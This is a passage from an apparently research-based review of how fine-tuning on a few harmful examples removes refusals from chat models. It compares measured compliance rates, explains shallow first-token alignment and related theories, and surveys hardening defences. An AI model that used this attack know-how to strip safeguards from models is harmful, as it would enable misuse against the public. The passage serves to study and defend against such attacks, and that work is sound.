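| Llama 2 7B | 80.0% | 95.6% |

The order of the two models is reversed. A plausible explanation is that Llama 2 refused less often but GPT-3.5, the more capable model, gave fuller answers when it did answer. Fuller answers get higher scores from GPT-4 but not from the word list. For GPT-3.5, we can separate the effect of the judge from that of the requests, because the word list gave 90.9% on Qi's test. Changing the judge lowered the rate by 1 point, and changing the requests lowered it by another 6. Qi's group does not report the matching figure for Llama 2, so we can't separate the two effects there, where the difference is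 largest.

The two teams' training examples came from different sources, which may also have contributed to the gap. Yang's group found that 100 examples from ten categories did somewhat more harm than 100 from two, raising the larger Llama 2 model's automatic harm score from 0.0138 to 0.0153. Neither team tried the other's examples, so it is unknown how much of the gap they explain.

Qi's group and Yang's group also used slightly different temperatures (0 and 0.3, respectively) when generating the models' replies. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that a higher temperature slightly raised the average compliance of fine-tuned Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral models.

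A simple formula shows how a judge can create a plateau:

measured rate = a × q

Here a is the share of requests the model tries to answer, and q is the share of those attempts that the judge accepts. More harmful examples can raise a to 1, but if q is 0.8, the measured rate will never pass 80%. With the same q, Llama 2's 50.0% after ten examples would mean that it tried to answer about 63% of the requests. The formula is too simple, because q probably changes with training too, since the average score of Llama 2's lower-scoring replies rose. Still, a model that levels off at 80% under a strict judge has not necessarily refused the other 20% of requests. Under the rubric, at most 29 of the 330 replies, or 9%, can have scored 1, the score for declining.

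The violation rate in Yang and colleagues' results levels off because the 13-billion-parameter model was already answering nearly every question after training on 100 examples. Beyond that point, the rate could not reflect any further gain in the helpfulness or detail of the answers.

### How precise the rates are

A test uses a limited number of requests, so its result would differ somewhat with another set of similar requests. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result. For rates close to 100%, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

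( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. The more familiar formula, p ± z √( p(1 − p)/n ), misbehaves near the ends of the scale. For the 56 of 59 requests that fine-tuned GPT-4 answered, it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 86% to 98%.

| Model and harmful examples | Compliant replies | Rate | 95% interval |
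|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 | 293 of 330 | 88.8% | 85–92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 | 287 of 330 | 87.0% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 | 303 of 330 | 91.8% | 88–94% |
| Llama 2 7B, 10 | 165 of 330 | 50.0% | 45–55% |
| Llama 2 7B, 50 | 265 of 330 | 80.3% | 76–84% |
| Llama 2 13B, 50 | 186 of 200 | 93.0% | 89–96% |
| Llama 2 13B, 100 | 199 of 200 | 99.5% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4, 340 | 56 of 59 | 94.9% | 86–98% |

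With 330 requests, a rate near 89% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5's small dip at 50 examples is well within that margin, and it disappears when responses are judged using the word list. The increases for Llama 2 7B between 10 and 50 examples and for Llama 2 13B between 50 and 100 are too large to be easily explained by the choice of requests.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test requests. They leave out variation between training runs, which depends partly on the order of the examples and, for small sets, on which examples the researchers drew. Measuring that variation requires training the model again from the start.

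None of the studies in the table reports repeating the training with the number of examples held fixed. Yang and colleagues sampled replies three times, but from the same trained model. Zhan and colleagues came closest by training GPT-4 on several random subsets of different sizes. Each resulting model answered nearly every test request, so their main result is unlikely to be a fluke, but this does not show how much two runs with 34 examples would differ.

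Compliance can differ a lot between training runs that are identical except for the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models on harmless data, training each model on each dataset five times with different seeds. They tested the models on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests.

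Even retesting the same trained model at a temperature above 0 gave different scores, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model criticised the user for a hateful request in one reply and complied with the same request in another.

The 9-point spread is the worst case from a different kind of experiment, so it can't be used as an error margin for the harmful-example studies. Every run in that experiment used the same thousands of examples. Two runs with ten harmful examples each could have no examples in common, so their results might well differ by more than 9 points. For Llama 2's 50.0% after ten examples, this variation between runs is probably a larger source of uncertainty than having only 330 test requests.

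Some recent tests are far smaller. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of protecting Llama 2 7B against harmful fine-tuning, using ten prompts and a single run for each version. The highest refusal rate after the attack was 50%. If that means five refusals out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%. The team cautions that such a test cannot establish the pattern it observed. The version that refused most often was also not the one whose replies got the lowest harm score from OpenAI's moderation tool, so the choice of measure changed which version came out best.

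### The minimum for 80% compliance

The published rates put the following limits on how many harmful examples it takes to reach 80% compliance. Each limit applies only to the judge in its row.

| Model | Harmful examples needed for 80% | Measured rates | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | at most 10 | 88.8% at 10 | GPT-4 score of 5 (Qi and colleagues) |
| Llama 2 7B | 11 to 50 | 50.0% at 10, 80.3% at 50 | GPT-4 score of 5 (Qi and colleagues) |
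| Llama 2 13B | at most 50 | 93.0% at 50 | Word filter and manual checks (Yang and colleagues) |
| GPT-4 | at most about 34 | close to 100% at 34 | Human labels, partial compliance included (Zhan and colleagues) |

The table can't be used to rank the models by resistance. Llama 2 13B's row gives only an upper limit, so it may need fewer or more examples than Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's compliance was measured with the most lenient judge used for any of the four models, and a stricter judge might raise its limit.

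The number of examples GPT-3.5 needed to reach 80% compliance depends on the judge. By the word list, compliance was 77.0% after 10 examples and 80.0% after 50, so the model needed between 11 and 50. In Pelrine's test with plainly worded requests, 100 examples were not enough.

Llama 2 7B exceeded the 80% threshold by a single reply at 50 examples and met it exactly at 100. If its true rate levels off at 78%, which the interval allows, no number of examples would bring it to 80% under this judge. Under a looser count, in which every reply scoring 3 or more is compliant, the published averages imply a rate between 54% and 79% after 10 examples and between 86% and 96% after 50. The minimum would still be between 11 and 50 examples, but the rate at 50 would exceed the threshold by at least 6 percentage points.

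The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has no row because Lermen's group did not publish the number of examples used. Its refusal rate is one of the most precise figures in this literature, with 5 refusals in 783 requests giving an interval from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### Answering and answering usefully

A model can stop refusing and still be of little help to someone with a harmful aim. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* gives the example of a user asking two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative. The judge recorded both replies as compliant, although one was a string of insults and the other was a vague remark about the economy. A tool that rates text for toxicity from 0 to 1 gave them scores of 0.899 and 0.040, respectively.

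The 2023 studies differ in how useful a reply had to be to count as compliance. With a word list, even a useless reply could count. Zhan and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if one expert judged that it gave useful information. Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the reply fulfilled the request, so a vague answer should have missed the top score of 5. But GPT-4 gave a 5 to answers that looked complete to it, and those could include confident answers with wrong facts.

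Indirect evidence suggests that the fine-tuned models could still give good answers. GPT-3.5 trained on 100 harmful examples scored 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness in conversation, compared with 8.00 before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than the original on some legal questions with one-word answers and better on some that needed a written response.

High compliance on familiar requests may not carry over to harder ones. When asked directly, Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4 answered 10 of the team's 16 harder requests, or 62.5%. The confidence interval is wide (39% to 82%), but it doesn't overlap with the interval for familiar requests (86% to 98%). Although the team chose the 16 requests by hand, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

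The team takes the fine-tuned model's answers to ten of the 16 harder requests as a sign of robust performance beyond the training data. But in describing its method, the team says that fine-tuned models tend to refuse requests unlike those they were trained on. The results fit a position between these two descriptions, since the model answered most of the harder requests but refused more than a third.

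Models do not seem to start refusing again just because a request falls outside the training categories. Yang and colleagues' models and Lermen's answered the great majority of requests in categories left out of their training. Zhan's harder requests were also more complex and more dangerous, and 16 requests are too few to tell which of these differences led the model to refuse.

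## Why so few examples suffice: measurements and theory

A model that answers many kinds of harmful request after training on only ten examples must have had the ability already. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) supports this with measurements on base models, which have not yet been aligned. It used the same 330 test requests and top-score rule as the 2023 fine-tuning study, which had the same lead author. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the base version of Google's Gemma 7B to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the aligned versions. Alignment had trained both models to refuse but left the ability in place, so harmful examples only have to undo the refusals.

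### Refusal in the first few tokens

The probability of a reply y to a request x is a product over its tokens, so the first token can be separated from the later ones, which depend on it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂, y₃, … | x, y₁)

If alignment brings the first factor close to zero for a compliant reply, the product is close to zero even if the second factor hasn't changed. Such a model refuses nearly every harmful request, but would still complete a harmful answer if it got past the opening. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment.

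The aligned Llama 2 model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the test requests. When the researchers started the unaligned base model's answers with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they gave the aligned model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, this rose to 57.0%. The aligned model still recovered fairly often, so its alignment was not entirely confined to the opening.

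They then fine-tuned the aligned model on the same 100 harmful examples as in 2023. At each token position they recorded the loss, the size of the gradient, and how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities had diverged from the original model's. All three were largest in the opening tokens, and the change was very fast.

| Gradient steps | Passes through the 100 examples | Harmfulness rate |
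|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 3 | 87.9% |
| 50 | 25 | 88.9% |

The last row is the average of three complete runs, and its step count is calculated from the batch size of 64. The first six steps produced nearly all of the change, and the other 44 added one percentage point.

These examples had brought the same model to only 80.0% in 2023. The learning rate, batch size, sampling settings and version of GPT-4 that judged the replies all differed, so the change has no single clear cause. But the examples themselves evidently did not cause the plateau at 80%.

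The new figures also add to the evidence that more distinct examples help even without more training. The harmfulness rate was 76.4% after the first four steps here, compared with 50.0% in the 2023 run with ten examples, although those four steps amounted to about a third as much training, measured by steps multiplied by learning rate. The differences in set-up limit this comparison too.

### Holding the opening tokens in place

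Large changes in the opening tokens could be a side effect of losing refusals rather than the cause. Qi and colleagues tested this by restricting how much training could change each token position. Their modified loss multiplies the usual gradient at position t by a weight:

wₜ = 2σ( βₜ × (log p_aligned − log p_new) )

Here p_aligned and p_new are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to the target token, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint. The two probabilities are equal at the start, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once training has raised the target token's log-probability by 2, the weight falls to 0.04 if βₜ = 2, so the token almost stops contributing, but only to 0.90 if βₜ = 0.1.

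The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later tokens. They also tried using the same β at every position. To see whether a constrained model could still learn, they separately fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Constraint on Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness rate after 100 harmful examples | Accuracy after training on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 41.7% |
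| Weak on every token (0.1) | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| Strong on the first five tokens, weak on the rest | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Strong on every token (2.0) | 0.5% | 2.1% |

The runs in the second and third rows treat every token after the fifth identically, so protecting the first five accounts for the drop from 86.2% to 4.6%. This is good causal evidence that harmful fine-tuning works largely by changing the first few tokens of a response. Gemma 7B gave a similar result, with 81.6% without the constraint and 1.9% with it.

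In the constrained runs, the protection depended partly on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, because the constraint has no effect until training has begun to change the model. Without this warm-up, the constrained Llama 2 reached 29.1%. Warm-up alone gave no protection against harmful examples (89.4%).

The test shows that a change in the opening is necessary under these conditions, but other things may change too. A model with a protected opening may have learned to write harmful continuations without producing the openings that lead to them. None of the reported comparisons protects only the later tokens. Another result suggests that depth isn't the whole explanation. A version of Llama 2 that the team had trained to return to refusing after a harmful opening still reached 55.2% after the same 100 examples.

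Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, studied which tokens matter rather than where they appear. They compared an aligned Qwen2.5 model with its base version and identified the 50 tokens whose probability rose most with alignment, averaged over replies to harmful questions. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". They then changed these tokens' scores as the model generated replies.

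| Intervention | 50 safety tokens | 50 random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% harmful replies | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to the tokens' scores | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 148, so it isn't surprising that the model began to refuse. Blocking the tokens is the more informative test, and it raised the share of harmful replies by only 8 percentage points. Even with all 50 tokens blocked, the model avoided harmful replies to 58.5% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that safety depends strongly on these tokens. They also name the base version as the model they intervened on, and if that is right, the test reveals little about what alignment added. Their other observation fits the first-token account better. As they fine-tuned the aligned model on data containing harmful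 examples, its confidence in the safety tokens fell together with its refusals.

### Why the change slows down

The mathematics of the loss explains why the first few steps matter so much. Suppose that, after a harmful request, an aligned model starts with a refusal with probability 0.99, with a compliant opening with probability 0.005, and with something else with probability 0.005. The gap between refusal and compliance, in log-odds, is

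ln(0.99 / 0.005) ≈ 5.3

The model computes these probabilities from a score for each option, called a logit. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is p − y, where p is the option's probability and y is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. With the compliant opening as the target, the gradient is 0.005 − 1 = −0.995 for compliance and 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 for refusal. Training moves each logit against its gradient. If the step size is 1, a single step raises one logit by 0.995, lowers the other by 0.99, and closes almost 2 of the 5.3 units. Repeating the calculation gives this course:

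| Steps taken | Probability of refusal | Probability of compliance | Shift in log-odds at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.005 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.195 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.532 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.243 | 0.731 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.860 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.928 | 0.13 |

The compliant opening rises from 0.5% to 53% in the first three steps and gains another 40 points over the next seven. By then, each step moves the model about a fifteenth as far as the first did, because the model nearly always produces the target and little loss is left to reduce. This loss saturation produces a plateau without any change in the examples.

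Llama 2's measured harmfulness rate slows down in a similar way. In log-odds, it rose by 2.9 over the first two steps, 2.4 over the next two, 0.8 over the two after that, and 0.1 over the remaining 44. The similar shape is useful evidence, but any match in the numbers is a coincidence, because the invented model's step size of 1 was arbitrary and a share of test requests isn't the probability of one opening. The invented model also keeps rising to about 99% by step 50, whereas Llama 2 stopped near 89%, perhaps because the judge gave some of its compliant answers less than the top score.

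In real training, the AdamW optimiser divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has been, so a large gradient doesn't by itself produce a large first step. But an example's gradient is the sum of contributions from all its tokens, so the opening tokens, which contribute the most, have the most influence on the step's direction. Later steps still shrink because the running estimate includes the large early gradients.

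Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals mostly in the first few steps. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to turn questions into database queries, and its harmfulness rate reached 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% after more than 600. When they fine-tuned it to summarise conversations, the rate was 22.1% after 10 steps and 25.5% at the end. They suggest that alignment had made the model very confident of opening ordinary replies with a polite phrase. The new examples start directly with the answer, so the loss on the opening is high, and the resulting large updates weaken refusals too.

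The results with warm-up support that explanation. Warm-up cut the rate after training on the summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and on the database queries from 15.4% to 3.3%, with no loss of performance on either task. It made no difference with harmful examples, so the two kinds of data probably weaken refusals for different reasons. Abrupt early updates seem to cause much of the harm from ordinary data, while harmful examples push the model towards compliance even when training begins gently.

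Saturation predicts a plateau as gradient steps increase. It predicts a plateau as examples increase only where more examples mean more steps, as in the 2023 runs on Llama 2. It also predicts that once a model has learned a compliant opening, further examples with similar openings will add little. It doesn't explain why learning that opening on ten requests should change how the model opens its responses to hundreds of others.

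### One direction for many requests

A shared internal feature could explain why so few examples suffice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in open-weight chat models depends on one direction in the activations, the lists of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. Removing the component along that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

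If a model used the same weight to decide whether to refuse every kind of harmful request, a few examples of one kind would be enough to affect the others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model scores how harmful a request seems as a, multiplies a by a weight w, and refuses if the result exceeds 2. A request about fraud has a = 4, one about malware has a = 5, and w starts at 1, so the model refuses both. Fine-tuning on fraud examples alone then lowers w to 0.3. The results fall to 1.2 for fraud and 1.5 for malware, so the model answers both requests, even though it was not fine-tuned on any malware examples. If it had learned a separate weight for each category, it would still refuse the malware request.

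The example also shows how some refusals can outlast others. A more alarming request with a = 8 would still produce 2.4, and the model would refuse it. Zhan and colleagues' GPT-4 behaved somewhat like this when it answered nearly all the familiar requests but only 10 of the 16 more dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues found high compliance in categories missing from the training data, which is also consistent with a shared feature. A shared feature is less consistent with the refusals of copyright requests by Lermen and colleagues' model, because many of those requests were fairly harmless and should have been among the first it answered.

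A shared feature would make the examples partly interchangeable, which suggests a rough way to think about how many are needed. Each example's gradient would have a part common to all the examples, which weakens refusal, and a part specific to its topic and wording. Averaging over N examples keeps the common part and shrinks the specific part by a factor of √N. If, to pick an arbitrary ratio, the specific part is three times as large as the common part in a single example, then it averages out to 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 times the common part with ten examples and 0.3 times with a hundred. Ten examples would then already push the model clearly towards compliance, and a hundred would do so with less noise from the specific parts. Measuring the actual ratio would help predict the minimum number of examples.

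The main objection is that Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by directly changing activations along one direction, not by training the model. Their result therefore doesn't show that training on ten harmful examples acts on that direction. Gradient descent could produce the same behaviour through other changes, such as a new preference for compliant openings.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied how far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing. They took the weights θ of an aligned model, chose a random direction d scaled to the size of each layer, and measured compliance at a series of distances α:

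f(α) = compliance of the model with weights θ + αd

Researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 80 harmful requests, searching the replies for refusal phrases. Each model kept refusing when its weights changed slightly, but beyond a certain distance from the original weights it lost its refusals almost all at once. The researchers call the region around the original weights, where refusals persist, a safety basin. General abilities, by contrast, declined gradually as the weights moved away from their original values.

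In one experiment, Llama 2 was trained on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, and its position was plotted after each. Every epoch moved it further from the original weights, and it ended outside the basin. When the same examples were mixed with 100 safe ones, the model stayed inside, with a compliance rate of 0.2%, even though that run lasted ten epochs and showed it four times as many examples, counting repeats. The direction of the weight changes evidently matters more than the amount of training.

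A basin with steep walls suggests that the first harmful examples would move the weights with little effect on refusals, and that a little more training would then have a large effect. If the walls are at different distances for different requests, average compliance over a test follows a steep S-shaped curve as training increases. Llama 2's rise over six steps looks like this, as does GPT-3.5's jump between three and ten epochs on the ten examples without overtly harmful text. A researcher who tested only a small amount of training could conclude that a model is resistant when it is close to the edge of the basin.

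We can't calculate a number of examples from the width of the basin, because Peng and colleagues measured it in random directions. By the formula they cite, the typical cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. A random change therefore typically has about a hundred-thousandth of its length along any particular direction, including the one that fine-tuning follows. A basin can be wide in nearly every random direction and still be very narrow in the direction that fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the weights.

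Results on model size confirm that the width of the safety basin along random directions is a poor guide to how well a model withstands fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues found wider basins in larger models, but Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally became more harmful after the same fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues also propose predicting how well a model will withstand fine-tuning from its average safety over random changes to its weights. Llama 2 scored higher than Vicuna on this measure and, after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, complied with 85.2% of 520 requests, compared with 89.2% for Vicuna. With only two models, however, a score with no predictive value would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

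That 85.2% also puts the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 above the 80% threshold at ten examples when the judge is a word search, although the 2023 result was only 50.0% with the stricter GPT-4 judge.

### A thin wrapper over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. They hypothesize that a model that has learned a function f usually responds to fine-tuning by computing g(f(x)), where g is a small addition they call a wrapper. If alignment is such a wrapper, further training only has to undo g, and how hard that is depends on how simple g is, not on how much the model knows.

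The researchers worked with small models whose abilities they could control. One model first learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one, and the evidence suggests that it did. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back its ability to count a and spoiled its answers for b.

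Retraining also restored the old skill faster than a comparison model could learn it for the first time. Fine-tuned models recovered it in 100 to 3,000 training iterations, depending on the set-up, while the comparison model needed 4,500 and a higher learning rate.

The team repeated the test with models that write simple children's stories. It trained the models to include plot twists when asked, then fine-tuned them to stop. Before further training, one of these models and a comparison model that had never seen a twist both included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 iterations of training on twists, the first model included them in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. Almost all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories, so the difference may be only nine stories against five. The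 training loss, which doesn't depend on counting stories, also fell much faster in the models that had previously been trained to write twists.

A strong preference for opening with a refusal would be a very thin wrapper. The wrapper account explains why fine-tuning chat models on a few examples barely changes their scores on ability tests, and why the models can then answer requests in categories the examples never covered.

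This account's weakness is that these experiments differ so much from a chat model. Counting letters is far simpler than judging whether a request is harmful. Wrappers also appeared most clearly at low learning rates, and a higher rate sometimes changed the underlying computation. The small models needed between 30 and 3,000 iterations to recover an ability, while Llama 2 lost most of its refusals in about five, so the numbers don't carry over. The account predicts that reviving an ability takes less training than learning it from scratch, but not how much less.

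### Compression and the pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an aligned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining because pretraining used so much more data than alignment. The paper calls this tendency elasticity, like that of a stretched spring.

In this argument, a language model is treated as a program for compressing text. A good compressor gives short codes to probable tokens. The total code length is the training loss in other units, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. The question is then how the compression of each dataset changes when the model must also fit new data.

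Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ the still smaller set used for further fine-tuning. Define k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|. For very large k and very small l, the theorem states that

(change for D₂ as l grows) ≈ constant × k × (change for D₁ as l grows)

If the pretraining data are 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, new fine-tuning disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. In the spring analogy, a larger dataset is a stiffer spring, so the same force stretches the alignment data's spring further.

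The proof needs several assumptions:

- All text consists of two kinds of token, 0 and 1, so each dataset forms a branching tree of possible replies.
- The model captures the probabilities in that tree exactly, down to a depth set by its size.
- The probabilities at that depth follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items have much of the total, with the same parameters for every dataset.
- The datasets are independent of one another.
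- One model compresses all three datasets together.

Ji and colleagues consider the Pareto distribution the theory's main limitation. The last assumption, that the model compresses all the data jointly, looks more serious for harmful fine-tuning. Someone who trains a chat model on ten harmful examples doesn't retrain it on the pretraining and alignment data at the same time. The theory doesn't account for the order of training, which has a large effect, as Souly and colleagues found when later training on clean data removed a backdoor.

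The theorem also concerns a ratio, and the absolute effect on the alignment data is tiny. In the last line of the proof, the change for D₂ is proportional to 1/k when k is large. Multiplying by l gives an effect proportional to |D₃| / |D₁|, the size of the new data relative to pretraining. For ten examples of 500 tokens and a trillion tokens of pretraining, |D₃| / |D₁| is five parts in a billion. Taken literally, the theorem predicts that ten examples would hardly affect the compression of the alignment data, though they would affect that of the pretraining data even less.

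The theorem's sign also conflicts with the paper's interpretation of it. The theorem uses a "normalised" compression rate, which the paper defines as a constant minus the ordinary rate. A lower ordinary rate means better compression, so a higher normalised rate should also mean better compression, but the paper treats a rise in the normalised rate as a deterioration. Unless the printed definition contains an error, the theorem implies that the model's fit to both older datasets improves.

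The experiments in the paper are more persuasive than the proof. The team trained base models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples began with better safety scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. All the scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

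In a separate test, they saved copies of a model at successive stages of fine-tuning and trained each copy on another's outputs. Training towards an earlier stage gave a lower training loss than training towards a later one in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was often slight with safety data (0.2654 against 0.2691 in one case).

Compression theory isn't needed to explain these findings. A model with more safe training gives unsafe replies a lower probability, so its loss on them is higher and its first updates favour compliance more strongly, as in the p − y calculation. That would explain the faster fall, though not the lower end point. The result also fits poorly with the spring comparison, in which a larger alignment dataset is a stiffer spring and should move less. When the team reversed the order, training first on negative film reviews and then on positive ones, the models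 showed the same elasticity, so recent fine-tuning may be easy to undo whatever its content.

### Whether any account predicts a number

None of these accounts gives a specific number of examples, such as ten or a hundred. Ji and colleagues leave the question of how much data elasticity requires to future work, and their smallest unsafe set had 100 examples. The other papers measure quantities that could help determine the minimum, but none provides everything needed to calculate it.

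| Account | What would determine the minimum | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tokens | The log-odds gap at the opening, and how much each example closes it on unseen requests | The second quantity, for sets of different sizes |
| Shared direction | How much of each example's gradient acts on the shared feature | Any measurement during harmful fine-tuning |
| Safety basin | The distance to the edge in the direction of training | Widths in directions other than random ones |
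| Wrapper | How complex the wrapper is | A measure of complexity for a chat model |
| Compression | The relative sizes of the datasets | A version for training in sequence |

The opening-token account comes closest to a usable prediction, because both of its quantities are easy to measure on an open-weight model. A researcher could measure the log-odds gap on a few hundred harmful requests, train separate copies of the model on 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples, and measure how far the gap closes after each step. If the account is right, models with the same remaining gap should comply at about the same rate, whether they were trained on two examples or ten. If they don't, the number of examples has an effect that the opening tokens don't explain.

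## Models trained to resist harmful fine-tuning

Developers trained most of the models in the preceding sections to refuse harmful requests, but not to keep refusing after someone changes their weights. If training models to keep refusing could raise the minimum number of harmful examples needed to remove refusals from tens to many thousands, the low minimums in those sections would be a result of ordinary safety training rather than a property of language models in general.

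More of the usual safety training doesn't raise the number of harmful examples needed to remove refusals. Rosati and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to refuse 10,000 further harmful questions, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples. At the lowest learning rate they used, its average harmfulness score reached 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the model without the extra refusal training. At the two higher rates, both versions scored between 0.73 and 0.76. The extra training may have made the model easier to change, which would fit Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more safety training lost their safety faster.

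### Three ways to harden a model

One approach is to simulate harmful training during alignment. The developer makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy on harmful data, checks how unsafe it has become, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will stay safer. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It makes this sum as small as possible:

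λ₁ × average of L_safe( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, L_safe is low if the attacked model is still safe, L_keep is low if the unattacked model keeps its abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses. Ordinary alignment would measure safety at θ. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take too much computing, so the team calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

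A second approach targets the activations that a model needs to write a harmful answer. Rosati and colleagues' method, representation noising (RepNoise), trains the model to predict harmful answers badly, predict harmless text well, and make its activations for harmful text look like random noise. The method relies on the fact that an answer can't reflect more of the request than the activations do. Information theory expresses this as I(Y; X) ≤ I(Z; X), where X is the request, Y is the answer, Z is the activations, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The early layers matter most. When the researchers left the first ten layers unchanged, the hardened model scored 0.73 for harmfulness after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, compared with 0.08 when they trained every layer.

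Both approaches start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead leave that material out of pretraining, so that the model has no hidden ability for later training to bring back. This requires filtering an enormous amount of text and training a model from scratch.

### Harmful examples in a customer's file

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results for different amounts of harmful data. It considers a vendor that aligns a model and then fine-tunes it on customers' files, and so can intervene at both stages.

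During alignment, Antibody trains the model toward weights from which a small step of harmful training would barely reduce the loss on harmful answers. This is meant to reduce the large gradients that make the first steps of harmful training effective. After this alignment, the gradients measured at the start of fine-tuning were smaller for harmful examples than for harmless ones.

During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example i in a batch a score and a weight:

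rᵢ = log( p(target reply) / p(standard refusal) )

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

An aligned model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. For example, if a batch has one harmless example scoring 2 and one harmful example scoring −3, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the harmful example has almost no influence. Because the weights in a batch always add up to 1, the scheme relies on harmless examples for comparison. It was not designed for files made up entirely of harmful examples, like those in the 2023 experiments. A vendor's screening would have to catch those files.

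Nguyen and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B using about 5,000 harmful requests, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on sets of 1,000 examples. Each set contained up to 250 harmful examples, and the rest were school mathematics problems. A moderation model judged the replies to 699 harmful test requests. The table gives the percentage of replies it flagged, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 0 harmful | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
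|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 2.1 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 27.9 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 19.6 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Lisa | 1.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Antibody | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Vaccine trains the model to tolerate small disturbances to its activations. Lisa switches between the customer's data and safety data during fine-tuning. Like Antibody, Booster simulates a step of harmful training during alignment, but it leaves fine-tuning unchanged.

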